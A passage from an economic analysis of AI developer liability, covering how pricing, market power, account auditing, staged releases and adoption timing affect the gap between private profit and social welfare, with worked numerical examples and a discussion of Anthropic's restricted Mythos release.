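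This discipline weakens if the agents' behaviour makes a shared disaster more likely. A disaster would destroy part of the firm's income but not the agent's score, so the agent gains less from useful work as the danger grows. The economy can then settle into a state with either little misdirected capacity or a lot. In the latter state, the expectation of disaster encourages the behaviour that makes it likely.

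The investors in Pinter's model know how their own agents will behave, and they account for the risk of disaster when they decide how much to invest. But each investor treats the probability of disaster as fixed, because one firm hardly affects it. Suppose there are 1,000 equal firms, and an investment by one of them raises the total expected losses from a disaster by $1 million. The investing firm bears $1,000 of this and ignores the rest. This is another reason, besides the wage effect, that firms in the one-sector version of the model invest too much in AI.

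To gauge the likely size of the problem, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central estimates implied a single stable state with fairly little misdirected capacity, which the shared risk made only slightly worse. Their more pessimistic scenarios implied much larger losses. Guesses by language models are weak evidence about the real economy, and because Pinter's model leaves out reputation, it cannot show that reputation fails to control the risk. But it shows that well-informed investors are not enough to control a risk that everybody shares.

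## How the developer's price changes the gap

A high price limits the harm a product does, even when nobody pays for that harm, because people use less of a product that costs more. In 1969 the economist James Buchanan argued that a monopolist already sells too little, so charging it for the harm it does may cut its sales further below the best level. Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* explains that Buchanan thought companies should pay for all their external harm only in "situations of competition".

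### When a markup does the work of a tax

As the earlier monopoly example showed, one more sale raises welfare only if the markup exceeds h, because the buyer values the last unit at roughly its price. (Where users differ, h here means the marginal harm.)

In that example (demand P = 100 − q, unit cost 20), the best quantity at h = 60 is 20 units, with a price of 80 and a markup of 60. How close the market comes to this depends on the paid share and on competition:

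| Paid share (s) | Monopoly: units sold | Monopoly: W | Competition: units sold | Competition: W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 80 | −1,600 |
| 2/3 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 150 | 20 | 200 |

Without liability, competition is very harmful here, while a monopolist's markup prevents half of the sales that would occur under competition. Under monopoly, welfare is highest when the developer pays for two thirds of the harm, but even then its profit is 400, twice the social welfare of 200.

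*Effluent taxation in monopoly markets* derives a general formula for how much of the harm a polluter with market power should pay. In the simple case used here, the best charge per unit is

**h − q\* × (fall in price needed to sell one more unit)**

where q\* is the best quantity. The second term is the markup that the developer would add on its own account at that quantity. In the example it is 20 × 1, so the charge should be 60 − 20 = 40.

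The discount matters less as the harm grows. At h = 70, the best quantity is only 10 units and the developer should pay 60 of the 70, or 86%. At h = 40 it should pay nothing, and at lower values of h the state should subsidise it. Buchanan's argument is therefore strongest for products that do modest harm, and has little force for a product that is barely worth having.

When a deployer stands between developer and user, both companies' markups reduce use. In the coding assistant example, the subscriber pays $70 and the real costs of a month with monitoring are $35, so the combined markup is $35. Expected fraud is $20, so one more subscriber who values the assistant at exactly $70 adds $15 to welfare. Without monitoring, costs fall to $30 and the markup rises to $40, but expected fraud rises to $50, so the same subscriber lowers welfare by $10. A regulator that looked only at the developer's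 own markup ($25 with monitoring, $30 without) would underestimate how much the price already discourages use.

A markup reduces the number of units sold, but unlike a tax on harm, it gives the developer no reason to make each unit safer. When h = 40, an unregulated monopolist happens to sell the right number of units, 40, and W is 800. If the developer could halve the harm by spending 5 more on each unit, doing so would raise W to 1,400 with the same 40 units sold. But a developer that pays for none of the harm won't spend the 5, however large its markup.

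This suggests an alternative to cutting the share of the harm that the developer pays for. In the h = 60 example, the state could charge the developer for all the harm and also pay it a subsidy of 20 per unit sold. The developer would then sell 20 units, the socially best quantity, and keep its full incentive to reduce harm. But subsidizing a profitable AI company to sell a harmful product would be hard to defend in public, and the state would need to know the demand curve to set the subsidy.

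### Evidence from cement and electricity

Economists have disagreed about how much Buchanan's point matters in practice. Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann argued in a 1984 article, cited by Microeconomic Insights, that the benefits of charging for pollution would probably far exceed any losses from market power. Goel and Hsieh (1997), in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, also found that such taxes can help under monopoly if the monopoly distortion is small.

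Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2016), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, studied the question quantitatively for American cement, an industry with few producers and high carbon emissions. They modeled regional markets in which companies decide whether to enter, how much capacity to build, how much to sell and when to leave, then simulated several ways of making the companies pay for carbon.

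The results support Buchanan more than one might expect. Microeconomic Insights reports that all four policies lowered welfare when a ton of carbon did less than $40 of harm and the policy charged for all of that harm. At $30 of harm a ton, making companies buy a permit for every ton cost society $18 billion. Some plants closed, which concentrated production further.

Part of this loss came from imports. When American producers cut back, foreign producers with similar emissions replaced some of the lost output. Coastal markets are exposed to imports and inland markets mostly aren't, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of imports from that of market power. Assuming carbon does $45 of harm a ton, the best tax was only $5 on the coast and $15 inland. Imports can explain little of the difference between $15 and $45 inland, so market power presumably accounts for most of it. Giving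 companies free permits in proportion to their output worked much better than making them buy every permit, for the same reason that the subsidy of 20 works in the monopoly example.

These simulations cover only the cement industry, which differs from AI. A cement producer's emissions depend mainly on how much it makes, whereas an AI developer can greatly change the harm per unit through monitoring and design. A discount on liability therefore reduces care more in AI than in cement. The lesson about imports may apply better to AI, because harmful users can move to other developers if only some have to pay for misuse.

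In *Do Two Electricity Pricing Wrongs Make a Right?*, Borenstein and Bushnell (2022) found that households in most of the United States paid more for electricity than its social marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit, including the harm from pollution. Utilities have to recover the cost of their networks through the price of each unit, much as AI developers have to recover the cost of training. But the difference between price and social marginal cost varied widely by place and hour, so a markup that is large enough on average to cover the harm can still be too small where the harm is worst.

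### Charging each buyer a different price

So far the monopolist has charged everyone the same price. Suppose instead that it charges each buyer the most they would pay, which economists call perfect price discrimination. It can then win another customer without cutting the price for everyone else, so it sells to anyone who values the product at more than the monopolist's own cost of supplying it.

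With a paid share of zero, the discriminating monopolist sells 80 units and earns 3,200. Users keep no surplus, outsiders lose 4,800 and W is −1,600. Quantity and welfare are the same as under competition, but the developer receives the whole private gain. Its profit therefore exceeds welfare whenever any harm goes unpaid, as in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. Buchanan's discount also disappears, because welfare is now highest under full liability, where the developer sells 20 units and both profit and W are 200. At a paid share of two thirds, which was ideal for the ordinary monopolist, the discriminating monopolist sells 40 units and earns 800, and W is zero.

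No developer knows exactly what each customer would pay, but many partly tailor their prices by offering several subscription levels and negotiating with large customers. Suppose the developer keeps its price of 60 for people who value the product at 60 or more, and adds a limited version at 40 for everyone else. If nobody switches to the limited version from the full one, the developer sells 20 more units. Profit rises by 400 and consumer surplus by 200, but harm rises by 1,200, so W falls by 600. If h were only 10, the limited version would raise W by 400. Economists' usual support for cheaper versions aimed at people who could not otherwise afford a product is therefore justified for a mostly harmless AI tool. However, unpaid harm is most likely to exceed the markup on the limited version, because that markup is only 20.

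### Too much research or too little

Pricing also affects what a developer chooses to invent. *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?* (Langlais and Li, 2024) studies a monopolist that makes robots, such as self-driving cars, which can injure bystanders. The robot can work by itself with probability *a*, and otherwise a human has to take over. Research raises *a*.

Each user gets a benefit of 1 when the robot is in control and v when the user is in control, where v varies among users between 0 and 1. Accident costs are lower when the robot is in control. The maker has to maintain the robot properly, and the user has to drive carefully. Courts can observe everyone's precautions and award full compensation, so the maker and the user take the right care under either strict liability or negligence, and the rules differ only in their effects on sales and research.

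Let K′(a) be the cost of a little more research. Society should invest until

**(best number of robots) × [(1 − v of the average user) + saving in accident costs] = K′(a)**

while a monopolist charging a single price invests until

**(number it sells) × [(1 − v of the last buyer) + saving in payments] = K′(a)**

The two conditions differ in three ways. The monopolist may not sell the socially best number of robots. It considers the last buyer's willingness to pay, because that determines the price for everyone. And it counts only the accident costs that it or its customers will have to pay.

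Suppose society would want 100 robots in use, and a small improvement is worth $20 to the average user. Leaving accidents aside, the improvement is worth $2,000 in total. If the monopolist sells 40 robots and the last buyer would pay $30 for the improvement, it expects to collect only $1,200 and does too little research. If it sells 80 and the last buyer would still pay $30, it expects $2,400 and does too much. When both sides face strict liability and users' values of v are spread evenly, Langlais and Li's conditions imply too little research. In general, the monopolist may do too little or too much research under every combination of liability rules.

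Liability can distort research in a more predictable way. Suppose that even with proper care, a robot does $20 of expected harm under human control and $8 when operating autonomously. Research raises the share of time it operates autonomously from 50% to 60%, which lowers expected harm by $1.20, from $14 to $12.80. If users face strict liability and the maker faces only negligence, users' expected damages fall from $10 to $8 and the maker still pays nothing. Users will pay $2 more for a robot that is only $1.20 safer, because some of the harm now occurs during autonomous operation, when nobody owes damages. If instead the maker faces strict liability and users face only negligence, the maker's expected damages rise from $4 to $4.80, so it is penalised for an improvement that makes bystanders safer.

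Langlais and Li also consider a monopolist robot maker that practises perfect price discrimination, charging each user the most they would pay, while a regulator sets its sales at the socially best quantity. Users keep no surplus, so the monopolist's profit equals social welfare plus any uncompensated harm. If the monopolist and users are both strictly liable, all harm is compensated and the monopolist does the right amount of research. If users are strictly liable but the monopolist is liable only for negligence, the monopolist does too much research. If users are liable only for negligence, the result is unclear, because research also increases the number of robots the regulator lets the monopolist sell.

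That ideal outcome requires a regulator, a court system and a pricing method to work together, which Langlais and Li stress would be hard to coordinate. The courts in their model also compensate every victim with a legal claim, so harm goes uncompensated only when someone was careful enough to escape a negligence claim. Real developers avoid payment in several other ways.

The published version, *Which Liability Laws for Robots?* (Langlais and Li, 2025), concludes that the extensive use of strict liability "never dominates" in a comparison of how many robots the monopolist sells and how autonomous they are. This does not show that strict liability is worse for society, because more robots or more autonomy can be bad for society when the robots injure people. In the 2024 paper, ranking the legal rules by welfare required further assumptions.

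### Per-use prices, subscriptions and free products

AI developers charge businesses mostly by usage, while consumers often pay a flat monthly fee or nothing. These pricing methods lead to very different levels of use, even for the same product. Let the demand curve P = 100 − q now describe one customer's monthly use, with h still 60 and a paid share of zero.

At 60 per unit, the customer uses 40 units. If she pays a flat fee instead, another unit costs her nothing, so she uses 100 units, the point at which one more would be worth nothing to her. Those 100 units are worth 5,000 to her in total, so that is the highest fee the developer can charge. In the third case, competition has pushed the price to zero and advertisers pay the developer 25 per unit, the full value of the advertisements to them.

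| | Units used | Profit | CS | Unpaid harm | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per unit | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Unlimited subscription for 5,000 | 100 | 3,000 | 0 | 6,000 | −3,000 |
| Free with advertisements | 100 | 500 | 5,000 | 6,000 | −500 |

The free product has the smallest gap between profit and welfare, 1,000, because it leaves so much surplus with its user. But society would do better with the per-use price, so a regulator that tried to minimise the gap would pick the wrong pricing method here.

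A usage limit can restrict use under a subscription, as a price per unit does elsewhere. A developer that pays for none of the harm would limit the customer to 80 units, since the 20 units beyond that are worth less to her than they cost to produce. A developer that pays for all of the harm would set the limit at 20 units, charge 1,800 and earn 200, which is also the best outcome for society. If the customer is liable instead, she has a reason to use less even though the fee is flat, and would stop at 40 units if she expected to pay the full 60 for each one.

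A price of zero also changes the choice between strict liability and negligence. In *Platform Liability Rules*, Hua and Spier (2023) study online platforms that earn money both from their users and from advertising or data. The platforms take the right precautions under either rule, but the number of people who join depends on the rule.

When the victims are bystanders and users pay a positive price, negligence leads to more participation than strict liability, which is Shavell's standard result. When the price is zero under both rules, participation is the same. Suppose each unit costs 20 including proper precautions, and advertisers pay 10 for it. Competing platforms then charge users 10 under negligence and 70 under strict liability, because the higher price also has to cover damages of 60. If advertisers pay 100 instead, that covers both the cost and the damages, so the platform charges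 users nothing under either rule. Strict liability then reduces the platform's profit but doesn't change participation.

This weakens one of the main arguments for strict liability, that it discourages excessive use, but only for products that earn plenty from sources other than users. If advertisers pay 50 per unit, the price is still zero under negligence but rises to 30 under strict liability. Also, when advertising is worth 100 per unit and total costs, including harm, are 80, society has no reason to discourage use. That conclusion depends on counting advertising revenue as a social benefit. If the advertisements mainly move customers from one shop to another, much of the 100 is a transfer, and heavy use may be harmful.

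Hua and Spier find the reverse of the usual pattern when the harm falls on users themselves. At a positive price, the two rules lead to equal participation, because users weigh the price together with the harm they expect to bear. At a price of zero, strict liability attracts more users, because the platform can't pay people to join but a promise of compensation works like a small rebate. Someone who expects $10 of harm from a free chatbot will use it only if it is worth more than $10 to her, unless she knows that the developer will compensate her.

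A free version without advertisements has a negative markup, so people overuse it even if h is zero. Developers offer such versions hoping that some users will later pay. That income may justify the computing cost, but it doesn't reduce the harm.

### Advice for developers that care about welfare

Some AI developers say that they pursue more than profit. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, ask what such a company should charge. (Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, one of the companies whose mission statements the paper quotes.) They start from Lerner's rule, the standard formula for a monopolist's price:

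**(P − c)/P = 1/ε**

Here ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The less customers react to a higher price, the higher the markup. For a socially minded company, the rule becomes

**(P − c)/P = M/ε**

where M sums up the company's motives. M is 1 for a company that cares only about profit. Caring about everyone else's welfare as well, with a weight of μ, lowers M to 1 − μ, because a lower price lets more people use the product. Concern for poor workers raises M if the AI competes mainly with them, and lowers it if the AI competes mainly with the rich. A wish to avoid sudden falls in wages always raises M, though less as time passes and workers find other jobs.

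Lehr and Restrepo apply the rule to 525 American occupations, assuming that an AI can do the work of each at half the cost of human labour. They express the markup as a percentage of the cost of production. The socially minded companies in their analysis value a dollar of other people's gains as much as half a dollar of profit.

| Company's aims | Markup at launch | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|
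| Profit only | 32% | 50% |
| Profit and total welfare | 15% | 20% |
| Profit, welfare, fairness and stable wages | 33% (low-paid jobs) to 15% (high-paid jobs) | 20% |

The profit-seeking company's markup rises over time because workers leave the occupation and stop competing with the AI. At first, a company that values profit and stable wages but not welfare charges even more than the profit-seeking company.

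Fairness mattered surprisingly little, because not all low-paid workers live in poor households. The average cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of income, and many of the poorest households have no earnings for AI to reduce. Raising pay in a badly paid job by a dollar therefore brought only about one cent of extra benefit from greater equality. In the best-paid jobs, the same dollar did about 12 cents of harm by increasing inequality, which is a reason to make AI cheaper there.

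Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a socially minded company with a lot of market power should usually price closer to cost, except perhaps in the first few years. They also oppose special taxes on AI to protect workers, because a monopolist's high price already protects workers at the expense of consumers. Buchanan made the same argument about pollution. The argument is weaker when several developers already sell close to cost, because lowering the price further does little good and concern about wages becomes the main reason to depart from the market price.

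The paper leaves out wider social harms and existential risks, and limits its conclusions to AI that is narrow or well aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend. Adding expected harm to outsiders shows how much depends on this limit. Suppose the developer pays for none of the harm and gives everyone else's welfare, including that of the victims, a weight of μ. Ignoring wages, its best price satisfies

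**(P − c)/P = (1 − μ)/ε + μh/P**

The first term on the right, which is Lehr and Restrepo's, pulls the price toward cost, and the second pushes it up. The two terms balance when h equals P/ε, which is the profit-maximising markup by Lerner's rule. A socially minded developer should therefore charge less than a profit-seeker if h is below that markup, and more if h is above it. In the monopoly example, the markup is 40.

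With μ = 1/2, the developer in the example would charge about 47 if its product harmed nobody, 53 at h = 20, 60 at h = 40 and 67 at h = 60. The profit-seeker would charge 60 in every case. At h = 60, raising the price from 60 to 67 costs the developer only about 44 of its 1,600 in profit and increases social welfare from zero to about 111. The loss is small because profit changes little near its maximum.

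If the law already makes the developer pay for part of the harm, its price starts out higher, and the advice can switch back to charging less than a profit-seeker would. At h = 60, a socially minded developer should charge more than a profit-seeker if the law makes developers pay for less than two thirds of the harm, and less if they must pay for more than that. Raising the price turns away harmless users along with harmful ones, so a developer that cares about victims would probably do more good by monitoring misuse first and then setting its price.

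### Whether the offset holds at today's prices

Buchanan's argument applies to AI now only if developers' markups are large compared with the harm from each use. Prices are falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

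A developer's markup can't be larger than its price. Suppose one question in ten million leads to a fraud that costs an outsider $40,000, so the expected harm h is 0.4 cents per question. Even a thin markup would cover this at a price of 30 cents, but at a price of 0.04 cents, the expected harm is ten times the whole price. Cheaper computing doesn't by itself reduce a fraud victim's loss, so as prices fall, the same rate of misuse causes much more harm relative to the markup.

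Epoch AI's figures track the price of a fixed level of ability, but many customers move to newer, more expensive models instead of paying less for the old ones, so their spending and the developer's markup on it may not fall. Newer models may also do more harm per use, or less if their safeguards improve. The fall in prices therefore matters most for work that older models already do well enough, which probably includes writing scam messages.

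OpenAI's losses seem to suggest that it has no markup. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's November article *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. If OpenAI were selling each use for less than it costs to provide, its prices would encourage use instead of limiting it, and any harm it didn't pay for would make matters worse.

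An operating loss does not show that price is below marginal cost. Suppose the monopolist in the example sells 40 units at 60 each, with production costs of 20 per unit, and spends 3,000 on developing its next model. It reports a loss of 1,400, but its markup on every unit is still 40. Conversely, a company that makes an overall profit may lose money on its free users and on the heaviest users of its flat-rate subscriptions, and for those users the price does nothing to limit harm.

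The offset seems most plausible for specialised business services, where the deployer adds a large markup on top of the developer's and misuse is rare. It is least plausible for free and very cheap access, which also suits large-scale scammers. A court or regulator that wanted to discount developers' liability for this reason would need to know each product's cost of serving one more use, and would have to recalculate the discount whenever prices fell.

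## How the choice of whom to serve changes the gap

A single price applies to every buyer, and a fraudster will often pay it more readily than a hobbyist. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can decide whom to serve. It can close the accounts of the users who do the most harm, and begin with a small group of customers and admit the rest later. If it publishes the model's weights, it loses both controls, usually permanently.

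### Which accounts to close

Suppose a customer pays the developer 20 a month for an account that is worth 60 to the customer and does 100 of expected harm to third parties. Serving the account costs nothing. Closing it would raise welfare by 40, the harm minus the customer's benefit. But a developer that pays for a tenth of the harm expects damages of only 10, so it makes a profit of 10 and keeps the account.

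That developer knew what the account was doing, but a developer usually has to investigate to find out, which costs money. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) studies this problem for online platforms that charge businesses for access to users. Some of the businesses are harmful to users and the rest are safe, and the platform has to audit them to tell which is which. This report applies the analysis to AI by treating the platform as an AI developer, the businesses as its customers' accounts, and the injured users as third parties. Hua and Spier don't make this mapping themselves, but they note that their basic analysis would not change if the victims were bystanders.

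In the notation used so far, and if customers pay no damages themselves, the developer's profit per account is

**λ(1 − e)(P − s·h_b) + (1 − λ)(P − s·h_g) − C(e)**

Here λ is the share of accounts that are harmful, h_b is the expected harm from a harmful account, h_g is the expected harm from a safe account, and e is the fraction of harmful accounts that the developer catches and closes. Auditing costs C(e), which rises increasingly fast as e approaches one.

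Suppose a developer has 100 accounts. Ten are like the one above, and the other 90 do no harm. Each safe account is worth 20 to its owner, so the developer charges everyone 20. Auditing can catch five of the harmful accounts at a cost of 100, eight at a cost of 200, or nine at a cost of 260. Society gains 40 from each closure, so closing eight is best, because finding the ninth would cost another 60 and closing it would gain only 40.

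| Share of harm the developer pays for | Harmful accounts closed | Auditing cost | Profit | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0 | 0 | 1,900 | 1,400 |
| 6/10 | 8 | 200 | 1,520 | 1,520 |
| All | 9 | 260 | 1,460 | 1,500 |

Full liability leads to too much auditing because the developer ignores what the closed account was worth to its owner. Closing the account saves the developer 100 in damages and costs it 20 in fees, a gain of 80. Society gains only 40, since the owner loses another 40. If the developer pays for only 60% of the harm, its gain is 60 − 20 = 40, the same as society's. Hua and Spier's general rule is that the harm the developer doesn't pay for should equal the harmful customer's own surplus. Safe customers have no surplus in this example, so under that rule the developer's profit also equals welfare.

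The case for such a discount is limited. In the example, society loses 20 from too much auditing and 120 from none. The discount also shrinks as the harm grows. If the account did 1,000 of harm, the right share would be 96%. The discount is also justified only if the harmful customer's benefit counts. If the owner is a thief whose interests society ignores, closing the account is worth 80, which is the 100 of harm avoided minus the developer's lost fee of 20. A fully liable developer gains the same amount. So the discount makes sense for a marketer whose automated messages annoy more people than they help, but not for a fraudster.

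Hua and Spier find that a platform audits less if it sometimes blocks safe customers by mistake, because it loses their fees. They conclude that the best level of liability is then the same or higher. But in their model, the platform collects everything that a safe customer gains. If a safe customer instead pays 20 for a service worth 50, society loses 50 when the developer closes that account by mistake, while the developer loses only 20. AI users seem to keep most of the value of the tools, so a heavily liable developer might be too willing to close safe customers' accounts.

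Hua and Spier also assume that the platform can't charge a customer more after finding that the customer is harmful. If the developer could raise the fee to 60 instead of closing the account, it would keep the account unless it had to pay for more than 60% of the harm. Hua and Spier accept that liability would have to be higher in that case.

Sometimes price alone can keep harmful customers out. If they had to pay for half of the harm they do, the service would be worth only 10 to them, and a price of 20 would exclude them without any auditing. The developer would choose that price, since cutting it to 10 would win back a tenth of its accounts but reduce its revenue from 1,800 to 1,000. Hua and Spier therefore find platform liability unnecessary when harmful customers can be made to pay enough, but fraudsters are often hard to find or unable to pay.

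Their case for liability is also weaker when the possible victims can refuse to deal with the harmful business, as shoppers on a retail site can. If shoppers see how carefully the site audits its sellers and take all of the harm into account, the site audits enough without being liable. Liability can even do harm if it leads sellers to take less care. In Zennyo (2023), *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, a platform left to itself accepts no liability for this reason, and a law that imposes it can raise or lower consumer surplus. Such a law does encourage the platform to screen out sellers who could not pay damages. This suggests that making an AI developer liable for its deployers' products would improve its choice of deployers but might make the deployers less careful.

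### How many customers to serve at first

Auditing works when the developer knows what kind of harm to look for. With a new model, perhaps nobody knows how much harm to expect, and a staged release is a way to find out.

Guerreiro and colleagues build their model around the choice of whom to serve. In the earlier case, there are 999 households, the product is worth $100 to each user, and every unit of use harms each person, including the developer, by the same amount. Suppose society now thinks there is an 80% chance that this amount is 5 cents and a 20% chance that it is $1. One user does $50 of total harm in the good case and $1,000 in the bad case, or $240 on average. Releasing the product to everyone would cost society $140 per user on average, but banning it would mean giving up a product that is probably worth having.

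Testing a product on a limited group can reveal whether its harm is small, though the test itself does harm. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a large enough group always produces information and that each additional tester adds less than the one before. Suppose 200 households always reveal the truth, and a smaller group of n households reveals it with probability √(n/200). If the period after the test counts as much as the test period, the best group has about 102 households and a 71% chance of revealing the truth. Society expects to lose about $14,300 during the test and gain $28,500 afterwards, because it releases the product only if the test shows that the harm is small.

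An unregulated developer would not run a test. It charges $100 per user and bears at most $1 of harm per user, so it would sell whatever the result. It sells to all 999 households at once and keeps selling after the harm becomes known. In the model, such a developer tests only when it expects to bear more harm per user than it can charge. When it does test, it uses too large a group, because it ignores most of the harm that the test does to others.

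### When the developer is more optimistic than society

Suppose the law charges the developer for all the harm after it happens. A developer that shares society's beliefs now expects to lose $140 per user from a general release, so it tests on the right number of households. But a developer that sees only a 2% chance of the bad case expects $69 of harm per user, well below the $100 price, so it releases the product to everyone. It will withdraw the product if the bad case turns out to be true, but by then everyone will have used it for a full period.

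The regulator could instead charge for expected harm in advance, at its own estimate of about $240 per user. This stops the immediate general release. However, the optimistic developer then tests on about 153 households instead of 102. The developer is almost sure the test will clear the product for sale, so it values the information more than society does.

The regulator would have to charge optimistic developers more to correct this, but it can't see what developers believe, so the optimistic ones would pretend to be pessimistic.

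Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator control the number of households served instead. It first either allows a general release or caps the test group, here at 102 households. After the test, it either approves the product for everyone or orders its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because any developer at least as optimistic as society wants to serve at least 102 households and will therefore serve exactly 102 under the cap.

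| Rule, with an optimistic developer | Households served at first | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 999 | −$280,000 |
| Damages after harm | 999 | −$100,000 |
| Tax on expected harm | 153 | $13,500 |
| Two-stage approval | 102 | $14,300 |

Two-stage approval performs best, but the tax achieves about 95% of the same gain. With these numbers, preventing an untested general release matters much more than getting the size of the test exactly right.

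Regulators already use similar schemes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "sandboxes" in 2015, where companies test financial products on a limited number of customers, and Guerreiro and colleagues count more than 50 regulators that have adopted them. American and German authorities run comparable programmes for self-driving vehicles. The EU's AI Act also provides for sandboxes, while the United States relies more on lawsuits after harm occurs.

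### Approval, liability and what the regulator knows

In an earlier, January 2024 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that testing plus regulatory approval was not enough, because the developer also chose how novel to make its algorithm and still made it too risky. Making the developer liable for all harm solved the problem if it could pay. If its losses were capped at its revenue, mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome.

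Testing and limited liability work well together in the example above. In the bad case, each user does about $1,000 of harm, but the developer can lose only the $100 price. Before any test, it expects to pay about $60 per user, which is the full $50 in the good case and $100 in the bad one, weighted by their probabilities. Because this is less than the price, it releases the product to everyone, even if it shares society's beliefs. Once a test reveals the bad case, the developer has no reason to sell, because damages would take its entire revenue.

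That result requires a test that reveals the harm perfectly. In the May 2026 version, some uncertainty remains after the test, and a developer with limited liability may then release a product that it should withdraw. Approval still works in that version, but the developer no longer chooses how novel its algorithm is. The two versions disagree because of these different assumptions. Real developers do decide what to build, which is a reason to keep some liability even where a regulator must approve the release.

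Both versions rely on a well-informed regulator. Suppose the regulator in the example put the chance of the bad case at 5% instead of 20%. It would expect $97.50 of harm per user, just below the product's value of $100, and would approve a general release without a test. If the true chance is 20%, this mistake costs society about $140,000 in the first period alone. Liability for actual harm depends on the developer's estimate instead of the regulator's. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability is the better tool when developers know much more than regulators, the two don't disagree much, and the courts work.

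The regulator also needs to see the results. In the model, everyone sees them, but a real developer often runs the test itself and has reasons not to record bad ones. The choice of testers also matters, because a trial among trusted customers may include no fraudsters. Such a trial can measure what an AI model can do but not how often the public will abuse it.

### Whether to wait or to learn from use

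Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make a case for slow adoption. Each sector of their economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and a sector that has switched may then be unable to go back. Society should switch a sector when

**extra output now > (chance of disaster now) × (chance of being stuck) × (total loss if stuck)**

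In one numerical example, society initially believes there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so the chance of a disaster in the first year is about 1%. When it arrives, half of the sectors that have switched are stuck with the new technology. Each year without a disaster lowers society's estimate that one is coming, which falls to about 8% after 20 years. The least dangerous sectors switch first, and all have switched after about 40 years.

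If the technology improves faster, adoption should take even longer, almost 60 years in the example. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. And with so much growth still to come, a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little.

Companies that bear only part of the damage from a technology adopt it too early, and sectors sometimes adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, so their sector could be among the first to adopt when it should be among the last. A rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date can change this order, while a uniform tax only delays adoption in every sector.

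The periods of 40 and 60 years come from severe assumptions. A disaster causes yearly damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and the new technology is initially no better than the old one. Society also learns about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many possible misuses before a technology is widespread.

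*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows how much depends on that assumption. In its model, harm is discovered only through use, and the chance of discovering it equals the share of possible users who have adopted the technology. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but also does damage of 30 in each if the technology is harmful. If the chance of harm is 40%, full adoption loses 2 on average in the first period (10 minus 40% of 30), but it reveals whether the technology is harmful. Society can then continue only if the technology is safe, which is worth 6 on average in the second period (60% of 10). The average total is 4, so immediate full adoption is better than waiting.

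This changes if nobody can undo the adoption. Society would then have a 40% chance of suffering a net loss of 20 again in the second period, which turns the total gain of 4 into a loss of 4, so it would be better not to adopt at all. If the chance of harm were 30%, the best irreversible start would be at about 58% of full use.

In a 2025 interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the only appropriate way to address AI's risks was to "ship product and learn". Gans's model supports this approach for products that a company can take back, but much less for those it can't.

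The best size for a first release depends on how likely a small group of users is to reveal the harm. In Gans's model, releasing to 1% of users gives only a 1% chance of discovering the harm, so a small pilot is nearly useless. In the example based on Guerreiro and colleagues, releasing to two households out of 999 gives a 10% chance. Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the harm. A few skilled testers can find out whether a model helps people break into computers, but it takes many students and a long time to find out whether AI makes them learn less. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends more small-scale experiments, instead of a pause in development, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. This is good advice for harms that a few testers can find, but small experiments may miss harms such as reduced learning.

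### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Guerreiro and colleagues treat this as an example of the testing in their economic model. They add that when they first presented the paper, many people found it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society.

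The example only partly fits the model, in which the testers are ordinary households and the purpose of testing is to learn. Anthropic chose organisations with software to defend, so their use of Mythos could reveal little about how often the public would misuse it. But the programme also gave defenders time to repair flaws before attackers had the same tool, a benefit the model leaves out. Such a head start reduces the harm from a later release even if nobody learns anything new about the size of the risk.

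The decision is also hard to explain by direct profit alone. The unregulated developer in the model holds back only if it expects its own harm per user to exceed the price it can charge. Anthropic may have feared lawsuits, new regulation or damage to its reputation, or it may have cared about the victims. We can't identify the motive from one company's choice, which is also weak evidence that a rival would do the same.

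A restriction is useful only while others lack a similar model. In June 2026, Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. If the seven-month estimate is right, holding the model back could have given defenders a head start of months rather than years.

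On 9 June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic can therefore restrict individual requests instead of whole customers. A programmer who triggers the filter by mistake gets a worse answer but keeps the account, so errors harm innocent users less than account closures do. How much harm the safeguards prevent depends on how well they recognise dangerous requests, and on how much the weaker model could still help an attacker.

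### Publishing the weights

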